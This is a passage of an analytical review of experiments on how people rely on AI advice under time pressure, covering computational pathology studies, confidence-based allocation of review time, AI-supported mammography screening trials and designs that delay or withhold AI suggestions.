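Rosbach and colleagues analysed one experiment for automation bias in *Automation Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Decision-Making under Time Pressure in Computational Pathology* (2024), for confirmation bias in *When Two Wrongs Don't Make a Right* (2024) and for anchoring in *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026). They describe the anchoring paper as an extension of the automation bias paper. The automation bias and confirmation bias papers have the same 31 starters and 28 finishers, the same breakdown by age, gender and experience, and the same test result for reliance. If all three papers report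 more reliance under time pressure, that counts as one finding.

The design combines features of person-first and AI-first experiments. The researchers had an unaided answer for every image, but in the second round participants could see the AI's estimate while they examined the tissue, as at the passport gate. They could also see examples of cells the AI had classified as tumour or normal, and switch on coloured dots marking the cells it had detected.

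Rosbach and colleagues trained the AI on one of the three public image collections they used. It was very accurate on about half of the test images and made substantial errors on the rest. These were the AI's actual errors, whereas Rastogi and colleagues and Hua and colleagues had planted the errors in their studies.

The researchers calculated that people needed about seven seconds to enter an estimate. Pilot participants found this too short, so the researchers raised the limit to ten seconds, the average time that the fastest of them took per image. After three quarters of the time, the screen blurred the image and the AI's advice. Participants could still answer after the countdown ended, so the time limit restricted looking more strictly than thinking, much like the short views in the face matching experiment.

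| | No countdown | Countdown |
|---|---|---|
| Average error working alone (percentage points) | 13.6 | 15.3 |
| Average error with the AI (percentage points) | 11.7 | 12.2 |
| Weight on own first estimate | 0.57 | 0.50 |
| Weight on the AI's prediction | 0.41 | 0.48 |
| Normalised reliance | 0.48 | 0.54 |
| Right assessments overturned by wrong advice | 19 of 280 | 19 of 280 |
| Average error in the overturned cases (percentage points) | 19.4 | 27.8 |

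Participants were more accurate with the AI, although they were also seeing the images for the second time. The countdown seemed to do less harm when they had the AI, but the difference could easily be due to chance (p = 0.46).

### Did the countdown increase the AI's influence?

The two weights come from a regression that predicts each final estimate from the person's first estimate and the AI's prediction. Rosbach and colleagues fitted one model to the cases without a countdown and another to those with it. The AI's weight was higher in the second model, so they concluded that time pressure strengthened anchoring, but they did not test the difference directly. Similar models in the same paper, with 234 and 297 cases, have standard errors of 0.04 and 0.03 for this weight. If the standard errors were about as large here, with 280 cases per model, the 95% confidence interval for the rise of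 0.07 would run from roughly −0.03 to 0.17.

The rise in normalised reliance is unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.017). But this measure also counts ordinary variation between the two sittings as reliance, and a countdown can increase that variation.

In the earlier example of people who ignore advice 20 points from their first estimate, the average score is 0.38 when their estimates typically change by 10 points and 0.44 when they typically change by 12. Two extra points of inconsistency would therefore raise the score by as much as Rosbach and colleagues found.

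The regression has the same problem. The AI's prediction and a pathologist's second estimate both depend on how many tumour cells are in the image, so the prediction can help forecast the second estimate even if the pathologist ignores it. Suppose the images vary widely and pathologists working without a countdown are about as accurate as the AI. If their errors at the two sittings were unrelated, the regression would give the AI a weight approaching 0.5 even if it had no influence on them. But someone misled by a few large cells will probably be misled by them again. If such repeated errors made up half of the pathologists' average squared error, the weight would fall to about 0.25.

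Suppose the countdown adds only random error, enough to raise the pathologists' average error from 13.6 to 15.3 points. The same calculation then gives a weight of about 0.34, a rise of 0.09 without any change in the AI's influence. These assumptions are illustrative, but the reported rise was smaller than 0.09. Rosbach and colleagues needed a group that judged the images twice without the AI to show how much estimates change on their own.

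The AI probably did influence the pathologists, but the evidence that a countdown increases its influence is much weaker. Frei, Oberson and colleagues (2023), in *Pathologist Computer-Aided Diagnostic Scoring of Tumor Cell Fraction*, asked 69 pathologists to estimate the same quantity in ten image regions, first alone and then with an AI's estimate and a map of the cells it had identified. The typical spread of their estimates around the true value fell from 9.9 to 5.8 points. A second look alone probably would not have reduced it that much.

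Even if the increase is real, it could be reasonable, because the best weight to give the AI rises with a person's own error. For a pathologist who is as accurate as the AI without a countdown, the extra error under the countdown would raise the best weight from 0.5 to about 0.56, almost as large an increase as the one in the table.

*Stuck on Suggestions* also compares good and poor advice. The AI's weight was 0.74 when its prediction was closer to the truth than the person's first estimate, and 0.30 when it was further away. Rosbach and colleagues take the 0.30 as evidence that pathologists could not fully disregard poor advice. But when a first estimate is far off, a second one will tend to be closer to the truth, and so closer to a good prediction, which means that people who ignored the AI could show the same pattern.

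### Right assessments that became wrong

A laboratory using direct sequencing mainly needs an estimate to fall on the correct side of the 25% threshold. Rosbach and colleagues counted an assessment as right if it did. Across 560 assessments with the AI, participants moved across the threshold to the AI's side 67 times. They corrected an earlier mistake in 29 of these cases and abandoned a right assessment in the other 38. The AI reduced the average error but did not clearly help with this decision, though the split of 38 to 29 could be due to chance.

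The paper's 7% rate of automation bias comes from the 38 harmful changes. The participants were judging images from public collections, so no patient received an answer from them, although a report quoted in The Pathologist, a trade publication, describes the figure as "real patients receiving wrong answers". Some of the changes may also have happened without the AI's influence, since a pathologist who estimates 23% one week could cross the threshold by estimating 27% a fortnight later, even without seeing an AI recommendation.

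There were 19 overturned assessments both with and without the countdown. This is the experiment's closest measure of harm from wrong advice, and it does not support the idea that time pressure makes people give up more right answers. But there were too few cases to rule that out. A simple 95% confidence interval for the change in the rate runs from about −4 to 4 percentage points, so time pressure could have raised the rate from 7% to 11%.

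Rosbach and colleagues argue that time pressure made these failures more severe even though it did not make them more frequent. The average error in the overturned cases rose by 8.4 points, from 19.4 to 27.8. The errors varied a great deal, however, with standard deviations of 17.4 and 20.7. Treating the cases as independent, the standard error of the difference is

√(17.4²/19 + 20.7²/19) ≈ 6.2

The 95% confidence interval runs from about −4 to 21 points, so the countdown may have made the errors much larger or slightly smaller. The researchers suggest that heavier reliance on the wrong advice explains the larger errors. Normalised reliance in these cases was 0.58 without the countdown and 0.65 with it, but this difference is just as uncertain, with an interval from about −0.12 to 0.26.

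The size of the error also matters less in practice here than it seems. All 38 assessments ended on the wrong side of the threshold, so a laboratory applying the 25% rule would make the same wrong decision whether the estimate was off by 19 points or 28. A larger error would matter if the laboratory used the percentage for something else or used a test with a different threshold.

### When the AI repeats the person's mistake

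The count of overturned assessments leaves out cases where the pathologist was already wrong and the AI agreed. In *When Two Wrongs Don't Make a Right*, Rosbach and colleagues call this false confirmation. It could seriously hinder correction, because a pathologist whose answer matches the AI's has no disagreement to prompt a second look.

The researchers expected time pressure to make false confirmation worse. They selected 216 cases in which the first estimate, the AI's prediction and the final estimate were all too high or all too low, and the final estimate was more than 5 points off. For every 10 points between a person's first estimate and the AI's prediction, about 6.5 points remained in the final estimate without the countdown and 5.6 with it. They interpret the smaller figure as weaker confirmation bias under time pressure.

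This interpretation does not follow. A person who always gives the AI's advice a weight of 0.4 will leave 6 of every 10 points, whether or not the AI agrees with them. The two results correspond to weights of 0.35 and 0.44, so they may only repeat the finding that the AI's weight rose under the countdown. The change is also uncertain because the standard errors are 0.04 and 0.05.

Rosbach and colleagues recognised that a fixed weight could explain the overall relationship, so they also compared cases where the AI's prediction was within 15 points of a mistaken first estimate with cases where it was further away. The AI's weight was 0.60 in the close cases and 0.43 in the others. This is a better test of confirmation bias, but the 0.60 has a standard error of 0.17, partly because it is hard to separate the influence of two numbers that are nearly the same. The 95% interval for the difference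 between the weights runs from about −0.18 to 0.52. The researchers did not split this analysis by time pressure, so it cannot show whether haste changes false confirmation.

Participants rated their confidence at 3.87 out of 5 on average when the AI's estimate was close to their own mistaken one, compared with 3.24 when it was further away. Agreement from an independent adviser is a good reason to feel more confident, but it is less reassuring if the same features of the image mislead both the person and the AI, as a large immune cell that looks like a tumour cell might. More time would help only if people used it to question an answer that already seemed settled.

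### Experience and confidence

More experienced experts had lower reliance scores. Rosbach and colleagues divided experience into four bands, from under 5 years to over 15, and found that the score fell by 0.06 with each band (95% confidence interval 0.02 to 0.09). This implies a gap of 0.18 between the lowest and highest bands. The lowest band had only two people and the highest had 15, so the result depends mostly on comparisons among people with at least five years of experience.

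More experienced pathologists may trust their own judgment more. They may also give more consistent estimates, which would lower their scores even if the AI influenced them just as much. Rosbach and colleagues acknowledge that a low score is not always good, because it can mean rejecting accurate advice.

People who were more confident when working alone in the first round later relied slightly less on the AI, by 0.03 for each point on the five-point scale (p = 0.050). Higher confidence in the second round was associated with more reliance, by 0.08 per point. Participants gave this second rating after making their estimate, so they may have felt confident because their answer matched the AI's, rather than followed the AI because they felt confident.

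The countdown barely changed average confidence in the second round (3.65 without it, 3.63 with it). People who rely on a feeling of doubt to tell them when to check more carefully may not feel much more of it when rushed. The analysis of experience and confidence did not include time pressure, so it remains unknown whether experienced pathologists cope better with AI advice when rushed.

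## Giving more time to the cases where the AI is unsure

Rastogi and colleagues explain that organisations can rarely give people more time for every case, even if it would help them correct the AI. For example, a multinational company that screens invoices for fraud may have tens of thousands to analyse each day. They propose giving people more time when the AI is unsure of its answer and less when it is confident. They worked out the conditions under which this is the best way to divide the available time, and then tested it.

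### Dividing a fixed amount of time

Suppose the AI is right with probability a. Given t seconds, a person follows its advice in a share R(t) of the cases where it is right and a share W(t) of those where it is wrong. If there are only two possible answers, then

accuracy after t seconds = a × R(t) + (1 − a) × (1 − W(t))

The first term counts the right advice that people follow, and the second counts the wrong advice they correct. The published paper omits the "1 −" in front of W(t) in the time-dependent version of this equation. As printed, that version gives the overall rate of agreement with the AI, so someone who accepted every recommendation would score 100%. The error does not affect the rest of the argument, because the appendix uses the correct form.

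Extra time may lead people to reject more of the AI's advice, both right and wrong. If each extra second lowers R by r and W by w, accuracy changes by

(1 − a) × w − a × r

This is positive only if w/r is greater than a/(1 − a), the odds that the AI is right. When the AI is right half the time, extra time helps if it reduces agreement with wrong advice faster than agreement with right advice. When the AI is right 90% of the time, agreement with wrong advice has to fall more than nine times as fast as agreement with right advice.

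Nobody knows in advance whether the AI is right about a particular case, so Rastogi and colleagues use AI confidence, which is the AI's own estimate of the probability that its answer is correct. They sort cases into low and high confidence and give each kind its own time limit. If p is the share of low-confidence cases, the two limits must satisfy

p × (time at low confidence) + (1 − p) × (time at high confidence) = average time available per case

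They then assume that more time never lowers accuracy on low-confidence cases and never raises it on high-confidence ones. Under this assumption, the best rule is to spend the shortest allowable time on every high-confidence case and give all the time saved to the low-confidence ones. This rule does at least as well as giving every case equal time or assigning long and short times at random. In practice, the researchers would keep the minimum above zero because the AI's confidence may be misplaced.

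The assumption about confident cases is questionable. Rastogi and colleagues reason that a person with no time accepts the AI's answer, and that with more time they move towards their own judgment, which is worse than the AI's when the AI is confident. But people who look longer can still take the recommendation into account. In the formula for weighing evidence, an unbiased person overrules the AI only when their own evidence makes another answer more likely to be correct, and an anchored person needs even stronger evidence. Neither should become less accurate than the AI, however long they look. Only people who overrule the AI on weak evidence do. The assumption therefore describes people who trust the AI too little, although the rule is meant for people who trust it too much.

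### If extra time helps on every case

If people benefit from extra time on confident cases too, the best plan is to divide the time so that one more second would add as much accuracy to a confident case as to an unsure one. In an invented example, half the cases are low-confidence and half are high-confidence, and there are 17.5 seconds available per case on average. Reviewing a case for t seconds raises accuracy by

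0.30 × (1 − e^(−t/10)) at low confidence

0.06 × (1 − e^(−t/10)) at high confidence

One more second then adds 0.030 × e^(−t/10) at low confidence and 0.006 × e^(−t/10) at high confidence. The two gains are equal when low-confidence cases get 10 × ln 5, or about 16, seconds more than high-confidence cases. With an average of 17.5 seconds, the best split is about 25.5 seconds for low-confidence cases and 9.5 seconds for high-confidence cases.

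| Seconds at low / high confidence | Gain at low confidence | Gain at high confidence | Average gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 17.5 / 17.5 | 24.8 points | 5.0 points | 14.9 points |
| 25.5 / 9.5 | 27.7 points | 3.7 points | 15.7 points |
| 35 / 0 | 29.1 points | 0 points | 14.5 points |

The best split of review time beats an equal split by only 0.8 percentage points, even though low-confidence cases have five times as much to gain. Most of the benefit comes early in a review, and an equal split already provides that early time. Giving all the time to the low-confidence cases does slightly worse than splitting it equally.

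Giving more time to low-confidence cases matters more when time is very short. With an average of 5 seconds per case, the best plan would be to spend 10 seconds on each low-confidence case and none on the rest, which would beat giving every case equal time by 2.4 points.

### An experiment with 479 people

To test their rule, Rastogi and colleagues recruited 479 people for the same student prediction task as in their first experiment. This time, to give participants information the AI lacked, they trained the AI on seven facts about each student and showed participants three more: how long the student studied, how often they went out with friends, and whether they had extra educational support. They again told participants that the AI was 85% accurate, although it was right on only about 60% of the 40 test cases.

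The AI's confidence was at least 75% on half of the cases and lower on the rest. The four groups with AI advice had the same average time per case, but participants without AI advice had 25 seconds for every case. Participants whose time limits changed worked through blocks of five cases with the same limit, so that they did not have to switch pace constantly.

| Group | People | Seconds per case | Accuracy, all cases | Accuracy on the AI's low-confidence errors |
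|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 95 | 25 | 61.9% | 61.8% |
| Constant time | 109 | 17.5 | 61.5% | 36.4% |
| Random time | 95 | 10 or 25 | 61.1% | 36.2% |
| Selective time | 85 | 25 at low confidence, 10 at high | 61.0% | 37.5% |
| Selective time with label | 96 | 25 at low confidence, 10 at high | 61.9% | 43.8% |

(The published group sizes add up to 480, one more than the stated total.)

Giving people more time when the AI was unsure did not improve overall accuracy, which was between 61% and 62% in every group. A small benefit is still possible, because the spread of scores implied by the researchers' tests makes any comparison between two groups uncertain by about 2 percentage points either way. Reliably detecting a gain of 0.8 points would take more than 1,000 people per group.

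The label, which told people whether the AI's confidence was "low" or "high", helped them correct the AI's low-confidence errors. People with selective time and the label corrected 43.8% of these errors, compared with 36.4% for people with constant time. People without the AI got 61.8% of the same cases right, so selective time with the label closed about 29% of the gap between constant time and no AI.

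Lack of time does not explain the rest of the gap. On these cases, people with selective time but no label had the same 25 seconds as people without the AI, yet they were right only 37.5% of the time. By the earlier formula, the wrong advice overturned about 39% of the answers they would otherwise have got right. For people who also saw the label, the figure was about 29%.

The extra corrections hardly changed overall accuracy. The AI was right on 70% of the high-confidence cases, so it must have been right on about half of the low-confidence ones and made about ten errors there. Compared with constant time, selective time with the label added about 0.7 correct answers per person on those ten cases. But overall accuracy rose by only 0.4 percentage points, or less than 0.2 answers out of 40, so each person must have given about 0.6 fewer correct answers on the other cases.

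Across the whole experiment, Collins noticed that whenever people followed less of the AI's wrong advice, they also followed less of its right advice. The AI was about as accurate as people working alone, so how much people relied on it made little difference to their overall accuracy.

Dividing the cases between people and the AI might have worked better than dividing the time. People without the AI were right on about 70% of the cases that the AI got right. If this was true whether or not the AI was confident, accuracy would have been about 68% if the AI had decided the cases it was confident about and people had decided the rest unaided. The real figure would probably be lower, since people are likely to find the cases the AI is confident about easier too, but it could still be higher than that of every group in the experiment.

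In a related approach called learning to defer, a system learns which uncertain cases to pass to a person and decides the rest itself. This leaves people with the difficult cases, which may tire them. *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation* (2026) therefore proposes a system that considers how many cases a person has already handled before passing on another. The paper tests the system with simulated human performance, so it still needs a trial with real reviewers.

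### Separating the effects of time and the label

The experiment cannot show how much of the improvement came from the extra time, because it had no group that saw the confidence label and had equal time for every case. The label might have produced the whole improvement, or people might have needed both a warning and enough time to act on it. Rastogi and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot separate these effects.

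Without the label, people corrected only 1.1 points more of the low-confidence errors with selective time than with constant time. The 95% confidence interval, again calculated from the spread implied by the researchers' tests, is about −5 to 7 points. In their first experiment, people corrected about 1 point more of the planted errors for each extra second. At that rate, the extra 7.5 seconds would have added 7.5 points. The genuine errors in this experiment may have been harder to spot than the planted ones.

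Adding the label to selective time raised corrections by another 6.3 points, with an interval from about 0 to 13. The label therefore seems to matter more than the time, but the data are inconclusive.

The random-time group could have provided a cleaner test of time's effect, because some members saw a case for 10 seconds and others saw the same case for 25. Rastogi and colleagues report only the average across both limits.

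Other research gives mixed evidence on whether a label would work alone. *Engaging with AI* (2025) found that showing the AI's confidence helped people follow the AI when it was right and rely on it less when it was wrong. But in *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026), a study of people answering questions with AI help, the AI's confidence did not strongly predict whether they switched to its answer. Explanations that referred to specific evidence in the question increased appropriate switching by 12%. A label that only reads "low" mayALERT people to be careful, but it doesn't show them what to check.

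### Why people rejected more of the AI's confident answers

People with selective time and no label agreed with the AI on 84% of high-confidence cases, compared with 88% in both the constant-time and random-time groups, so they lost some of the benefit of the AI's better advice. Rastogi and colleagues had expected people to agree with the AI more often on these cases when they had only 10 seconds.

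The researchers suspect that selective time made people distrust the AI. Participants had time to examine its answers closely only on cases where it was wrong about half the time, so they may have concluded that it was less accurate than it was. Participants did not know why the time limits varied. The label gave them a reason, and the researchers report that it reduced the problem.

Haste could also have caused some of the disagreement, since people who misread a student's record in 10 seconds may reject good advice by mistake, but it was probably not the main cause. The random-time group had the same 10-second limit for about half of its cases and still agreed with the AI 87.9% of the time. If haste were the main cause, agreement in that group should also have fallen, by about half as much.

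Any system that saves people's attention for cases where the AI is unsure has a practical difficulty, because people then learn about the AI mostly from its weakest answers.

### When the AI is confidently wrong

The rule works worst when the AI is confident and wrong, because it allows the least time for the advice that people most need to question. Seeing that the AI is confident may make this worse, since *As Confidence Aligns* (2025) found that people's confidence in their own decisions moved towards the AI's stated confidence, though less when they received feedback as they worked.

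In Rastogi and colleagues' experiment, the AI was confident but wrong in about six cases. People working without the AI for 25 seconds got only 29.8% of these cases right, so the facts about the students probably misled them too. The published figures imply that people with selective time and no label corrected about 21%. More time could not have helped people correct many of these errors, but in other tasks they may be able to see what a confident AI has missed.

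The rule works only if the AI's confidence separates cases where checking is valuable from cases where it is not. In the invented example, the split of 25.5 and 9.5 seconds gains 0.8 points over equal time if the AI sorts every case correctly. The same split loses 1.1 points if the AI's confidence is unrelated to how much a case would benefit from review, and 2.9 points if the AI sorts every case incorrectly. The AI has to sort about 79% of cases correctly for the split to match equal time. At that level of accuracy, the best split would be narrower, at about 21.5 and 13.5 seconds.

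The AI's confidence also needs to be well calibrated, so that it is right on 80% of the cases where its confidence is 80%. The AI in the experiment was overconfident. The researchers chose cases that spread its confidence evenly between 50% and 100%, so its confidence averaged about 87% on the high-confidence cases, but it was right on only 70% of them. With a fixed threshold, overconfidence puts too many cases in the group that gets little time.

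Raising the confidence threshold can fix this problem if the AI is still more confident when it is right than when it is wrong. In an experiment in *Learning to Trust* (Li and Steyvers, 2026), the overconfident AI was typically about 88% confident when right and 50% confident when wrong. With a threshold of 50%, about half of its errors would count as confident. A threshold of about 73% would reduce that to about 2%. No threshold would help if the AI were equally confident in its right and wrong answers.

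Li and Steyvers also tested whether people could learn to make this correction themselves. They asked 200 people to judge from the AI's confidence whether its answers were right, and told them after each of 50 trials whether they had judged correctly. With the overconfident AI, people initially accepted 62% of its wrong answers, but by the last ten trials they accepted only 19%. The researchers modelled each person's view of the AI as

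log-odds that the AI is right = b + w × log-odds of its stated confidence

Here b is the person's general trust in the AI, and w is how much they respond to changes in its confidence. Adjusting to an overconfident AI mostly means lowering b. Another group had an AI that was wrong more often when it was more confident, so they had to make w negative. In that group, 44% failed to learn the pattern.

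Reviewers at work often do not find out whether an answer was right. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026), people adjusted to the quality of an AI's advice only when they saw the correct answers. Without that feedback, an AI that was always wrong persuaded them as much as one that was always right. A passport operator who never hears about missed impostors is unlikely to notice that the AI's "high confidence" answers are wrong more often than they should be.

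Confident errors are common in some current systems. *Can Legal AI Know When It Is Wrong?* (2026) asked chatbots to decide legal cases and rate their confidence out of 10. ChatGPT was wrong with a confidence of 9 or 10 in 6.7% of all cases, Perplexity AI in 15.0% and Meta AI in 31.7%. If reviewers were given more time only when confidence was below 9, they would have to review all these errors quickly.

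A stricter confidence threshold would catch more of the AI's errors but save less time. *JEV-as-a-Judge* (2026) points out this trade-off for AI systems that evaluate other AIs' answers and pass uncertain cases on for further review. A system that is rarely confident makes few confident errors, but people can safely accept few of its answers without checking them.

### Breast screening with selective review

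The largest tests of selective review come from breast screening, where two radiologists traditionally read each set of images. The review *Artificial intelligence in breast cancer screening* describes designs in which software automatically clears the lowest-risk 20% to 70% of images.

*Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025) followed about 460,000 women in Germany. The software tagged 56.7% of examinations as "normal" and left the tag off when it was less sure. If a radiologist cleared an examination that the software had rated highly suspicious, an alert prompted them to look again. The radiologists decided how long to spend on each examination. Their median reading time was 16 seconds for examinations tagged "normal", 30 seconds for those with neither a tag nor an alert, and 99 seconds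 for those rated highly suspicious.

These radiologists therefore spent more time on uncertain cases than on confidently normal ones, as Rastogi and colleagues recommend. But they spent the most time on cases where the AI was confident that something was wrong. The alert appeared only after a radiologist had reached a different conclusion, so disagreement rather than uncertainty triggered the second look. The alert led to 204 cancer diagnoses. Such an alert catches cancers that the radiologist misses, but not those that the software has confidently called normal.

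The study offers some evidence on whether the "normal" tag led radiologists to miss those cancers. The software assessed every examination, but radiologists saw its results only if they used its viewer. Among examinations that the software tagged as normal, they found 20 cancers in 154,891 women when one or both radiologists used the viewer, and 25 in 107,164 women when neither did. At the second group's rate, they would have found about 36 cancers in the first group instead of 20.

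This result is consistent with the harm expected from a confident label, but it may have other causes. Radiologists chose when to use the viewer, so the two groups of women may have differed. Among women the software considered normal, radiologists also recalled slightly more for further tests when they used the viewer (1.2%) than when they didn't (1.1%). If the tag had made them dismiss suspicious signs, they should have recalled fewer. There were also so few cancers that chance could just about explain the result.

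After adjusting for differences between the groups, Eisemann and colleagues estimated that radiologists found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women with the AI and 5.7 without it. The number of recalls was about the same. Any cancers missed because of the "normal" tag were therefore few compared with the extra cancers found elsewhere.

The Swedish MASAI trial provides stronger evidence because it randomly assigned women to AI-supported or standard screening. The software scored each examination from 1 to 10. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* explains that one radiologist read examinations scored 1 to 9 and two read those scored 10. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* reports that this reduced the number of readings by 44.2%.

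*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports later results for the trial's 105,915 women. Doctors diagnosed interval cancers, which appear between screening rounds, in 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI-supported screening and 1.76 per 1,000 with standard screening. The trial was designed to test whether AI support made this rate much worse, and found that it did not. AI-supported screening also detected a higher share of cancers, 80.5% compared with 73.8%, with no increase in false alarms.

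MASAI shows that an organisation can safely reduce human review where an AI rates the risk as low, at least in a task like this one. It does not show that dividing effort this way improved detection, because the software also helped radiologists find suspicious areas. The trial cannot separate the effect of that help from the effect of the second reader, much as Rastogi and colleagues could not separate the effect of the label from the effect of the time. The trial also allocated readers rather than reading time, and an additional radiologist brings an independent judgment that a longer look by the same person does not.

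Norwegian screening data indicate roughly how many errors could be among the cases that get less review. *Retrospective evaluation of a CE-marked AI system, including 1,017,208 mammography screening examinations* found that only 1.8% of the cancers detected at screening were among the 70% of examinations with the lowest risk scores. The software performed much worse on cancers that screening had missed. *Performance across different versions* found that the version used in MASAI gave a score of 10 to only 45% of women who later developed an interval cancer. The trial's rule would have assigned a single reader to the other 55%. Some of those cancers were probably not visible at the time, so a second reader would not have found them all.

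### Deciding what to check without relying on AI confidence

A system can also allocate time using information about the reviewer. In *Adjust for Trust* (2025), people had to wait 10 seconds before their final decision whenever their trust in the AI was above 8 out of 10. This improved their accuracy and reduced inappropriate reliance. People's trust tends to be high when the AI seems confident, so this rule could add time to some of the cases that Rastogi and colleagues' rule would give less time.

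Organisations can also use past reviews to learn where human checking is useful. *Allocating Human Oversight in AI-Enabled Analytics* (Ye, Lyu and Tao, 2026) presents a method that compares human answers with the AI's predictions as the answers come in, and directs more checking to the kinds of task where it improves the results most. The method matched the accuracy of dividing the checking equally among them, with up to 22.7% fewer human answers in one comparison and 4.5% fewer in another. It estimates overall quantities rather than deciding individual cases, and it does not address whether the AI's answer might influence the human one.

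Either approach still needs some checks on cases that seem safe. *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (2026) simulated reviews of payments in the American food assistance programme. When the AI detected fewer errors than expected, 17 jurisdictions could reach their target by reviewing only the cases it flagged, compared with 25 if they also reviewed other cases in the ordinary way. Even if the AI had found every error of the kinds it could detect, these numbers would have risen only to 21 and 27, because it could not detect some kinds of error.

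*Counting the Bandages* (2026) gives a rule for how many checks an organisation needs before it stops reviewing a type of case. If the true error rate is q, the chance of finding no errors in n independent checks is (1 − q)^n, which falls to 5% when n is about 3/q. An organisation that can tolerate an error rate of 4.5% therefore needs about 67 consecutive error-free checks. One that can tolerate only 0.1%, the rate at which Frontex expected passport gates to accept impostors, needs about 3,000. Checkers should not see the AI's answer first, or they may miss the same errors, made by the AI with high confidence, as the reviewers who had only 10 seconds.

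## Changing when and how the advice is shown

Designers can also keep the time limit and change when or how the advice is shown. They can hold it back until the person has answered, make people ask or wait for it, explain it, or vary it from person to person. Most of these designs are meant to get people to examine the case before the AI's answer can sway them. These designs usually add seconds to each decision, so one that helps people with plenty of time may not suit people working through a queue.

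### Making people think before they see the answer

Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested three "cognitive forcing functions", features that push people to think about a case before accepting advice. Their 199 participants looked at pictures of meals, picked out the ingredient with the most carbohydrate and chose a replacement with a similar flavour. In one design, participants had to click a button to see the AI's suggestion. In another, they answered first and could then revise. In the third, they waited 30 seconds for the suggestion while a message read "AI is processing the image". Other participants saw the suggestion and an explanation immediately, or worked without the AI.

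The simulated AI was right on 75% of meals. On the rest it overlooked the ingredient with the most carbohydrate, which was still visible in the picture. People working alone found that ingredient on 49% of these meals. When the advice appeared immediately, people found it on only 8%, and with one of the forcing designs they found it on 27%. By the earlier formula, wrong advice shown immediately overturned about 84% of the answers people would otherwise have got right, compared with about 45% with forcing.

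Across all the meals, however, accuracy at finding the ingredient was 56% with immediate advice and 57% with forcing. These averages imply that, on meals where the AI was right, people were right about 72% of the time with immediate advice and about 67% with forcing. Out of 100 meals, forcing therefore led people to correct about five more of the AI's errors but miss about four more answers that the AI had right. The estimate of four is uncertain, and the true number could be zero or more than twice as large.

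If the same rates applied elsewhere, forcing would raise overall accuracy only when the AI was right less than about 79% of the time. With software as accurate as Hua and colleagues' (92.3%), forcing would lead to about three fewer right answers per 100 cases. A border agency might still accept this, since admitting an impostor is worse than questioning a genuine traveller for another minute.

Participants had no deadline, and Buçinca and colleagues did not measure how long each design took. The study, including questionnaires, took an average of 15 minutes for 26 meals, or less than 35 seconds per meal. A 30-second wait is therefore nearly as long as a typical decision. The three designs did not differ significantly, so there is no clear reason to choose the wait over the other two.

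The researchers also worry that forcing mainly helps people who enjoy thinking hard, a trait psychologists call need for cognition. On meals with wrong advice, forcing raised the share of fully correct answers from 2% to 11% among people high in this trait, and from 3% to about 6% among the others. But the 95% confidence interval for the difference between these gains runs from roughly −2 to 14 points. Both groups also improved by similar amounts at finding the right ingredient, so the evidence that forcing mainly helps people high in this trait is weak.

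Of the three designs, only the answer-first design has been tested directly under time pressure. In the logic puzzles, Swaroop and colleagues found that hurried participants who answered before seeing the advice accepted 44% of bad recommendations, while those who saw it from the start accepted 59%. The answer-first group took 14 seconds longer per puzzle.

### When the wrong advice comes second

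People who answer before seeing an AI's advice can still abandon a correct answer afterwards. Agudo, Liberal and colleagues (2024), in *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process*, asked 150 people in Spain to read witness statements about three crimes and rate the probability of the defendant's guilt as high, medium or low. Within each case, all the statements supported the same verdict. In the last case, a fictitious AI system gave the opposite verdict.

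Of the people who judged this case before seeing the AI's verdict, 66% got it right, compared with 37% of those who saw the verdict first. The first group then saw the verdict and could confirm or change their answer, after which only 43% were right. At the same step, 34% of the group that saw the verdict first were right, and the difference between 43% and 34% could easily be due to chance.

Only 10 of the 74 people who judged first accepted the wrong verdict outright, as did 15 of the 76 in the other group. Most of the other wrong answers were "medium", which 32 people in the first group and 35 in the second chose. Some of them may have been unsure all along, but we would also expect this answer from people who start at one answer and move part of the way towards another. A researcher who counted only agreement with the AI would have classed all of these people as resisting its advice.

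In a second experiment, 260 people judged nine cases, and the AI was wrong on three. With the AI's verdict on the screen, 31% of those who had judged first got all three of these cases right, compared with 30% of those who had not. Agudo and colleagues conclude that the wrong verdict cancelled the benefit of judging first. The experiment cannot show how many right answers the wrong verdict overturned, because participants gave their own judgments on a scale from 0 to 100 but used the three-point scale when responding to the AI. Neither experiment had a time limit.

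Agudo and colleagues suggest that the person decide and the AI give a second opinion, with another person or a committee settling any disagreement. This would protect the first answer better than asking the same person to reconsider, but it takes up someone else's time.

*AI-augmented decision-making in face matching* (Kokje, Lermer and colleagues, 2026) tested a less demanding version with 86 people and an AI that was right on 92.5% of pairs. In one condition, participants saw the AI's answer from the start. In the other, they answered first and saw the AI's answer only if it differed from theirs. The table shows the results per 100 pairs.

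| Outcome | AI's answer shown from the start | AI's answer shown only after disagreement |
|---|---|---|
| AI wrong, person right | 5.4 | 4.7 |
| AI wrong, person wrong | 2.1 | 2.8 |
| AI right, person wrong | 5.6 | 4.0 |
| AI right, person right | 86.9 | 88.5 |

Kokje and colleagues conclude that delayed advice can reduce overreliance but makes people reject more good advice. In this experiment, however, people who answered first rejected good advice less often and corrected fewer of the AI's errors, 62% instead of 72%. The conclusion about overreliance holds for the wrong answers participants saw, since they accepted fewer of those. But on pairs the AI got wrong, about a quarter of first answers already matched its mistake, so no message appeared to prompt people to reconsider.

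The messages also did some harm. When the AI was wrong, 74% of people's first answers were right, hardly better than the 72% when they saw the wrong advice from the start. People then gave up 16% of those right answers after learning that the AI disagreed. Perhaps a message that appears only after a disagreement looks like a correction, even though the researchers had warned participants that the AI might be wrong. Only about 64% of the messages were right, because no message appeared in the many cases where the person and the AI were both right.

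This design adds little time because people had to decide again on only about 15% of pairs. But participants worked at their own pace, and a deadline could make the design less effective. Hurried people make more mistakes in their first answers, and they get no warning when their mistake matches the AI's.

### Advice on request

In another of Kokje and colleagues' experiments, 80 people could press a key to see the AI's answer, and did so on 27% of pairs. Overall accuracy was about the same as when the AI's answer was always visible, but the errors were again distributed differently. When the AI was right, people with advice on request did slightly worse, because they often went without help they needed. When it was wrong, they seemed to do better, though the difference was not significant.

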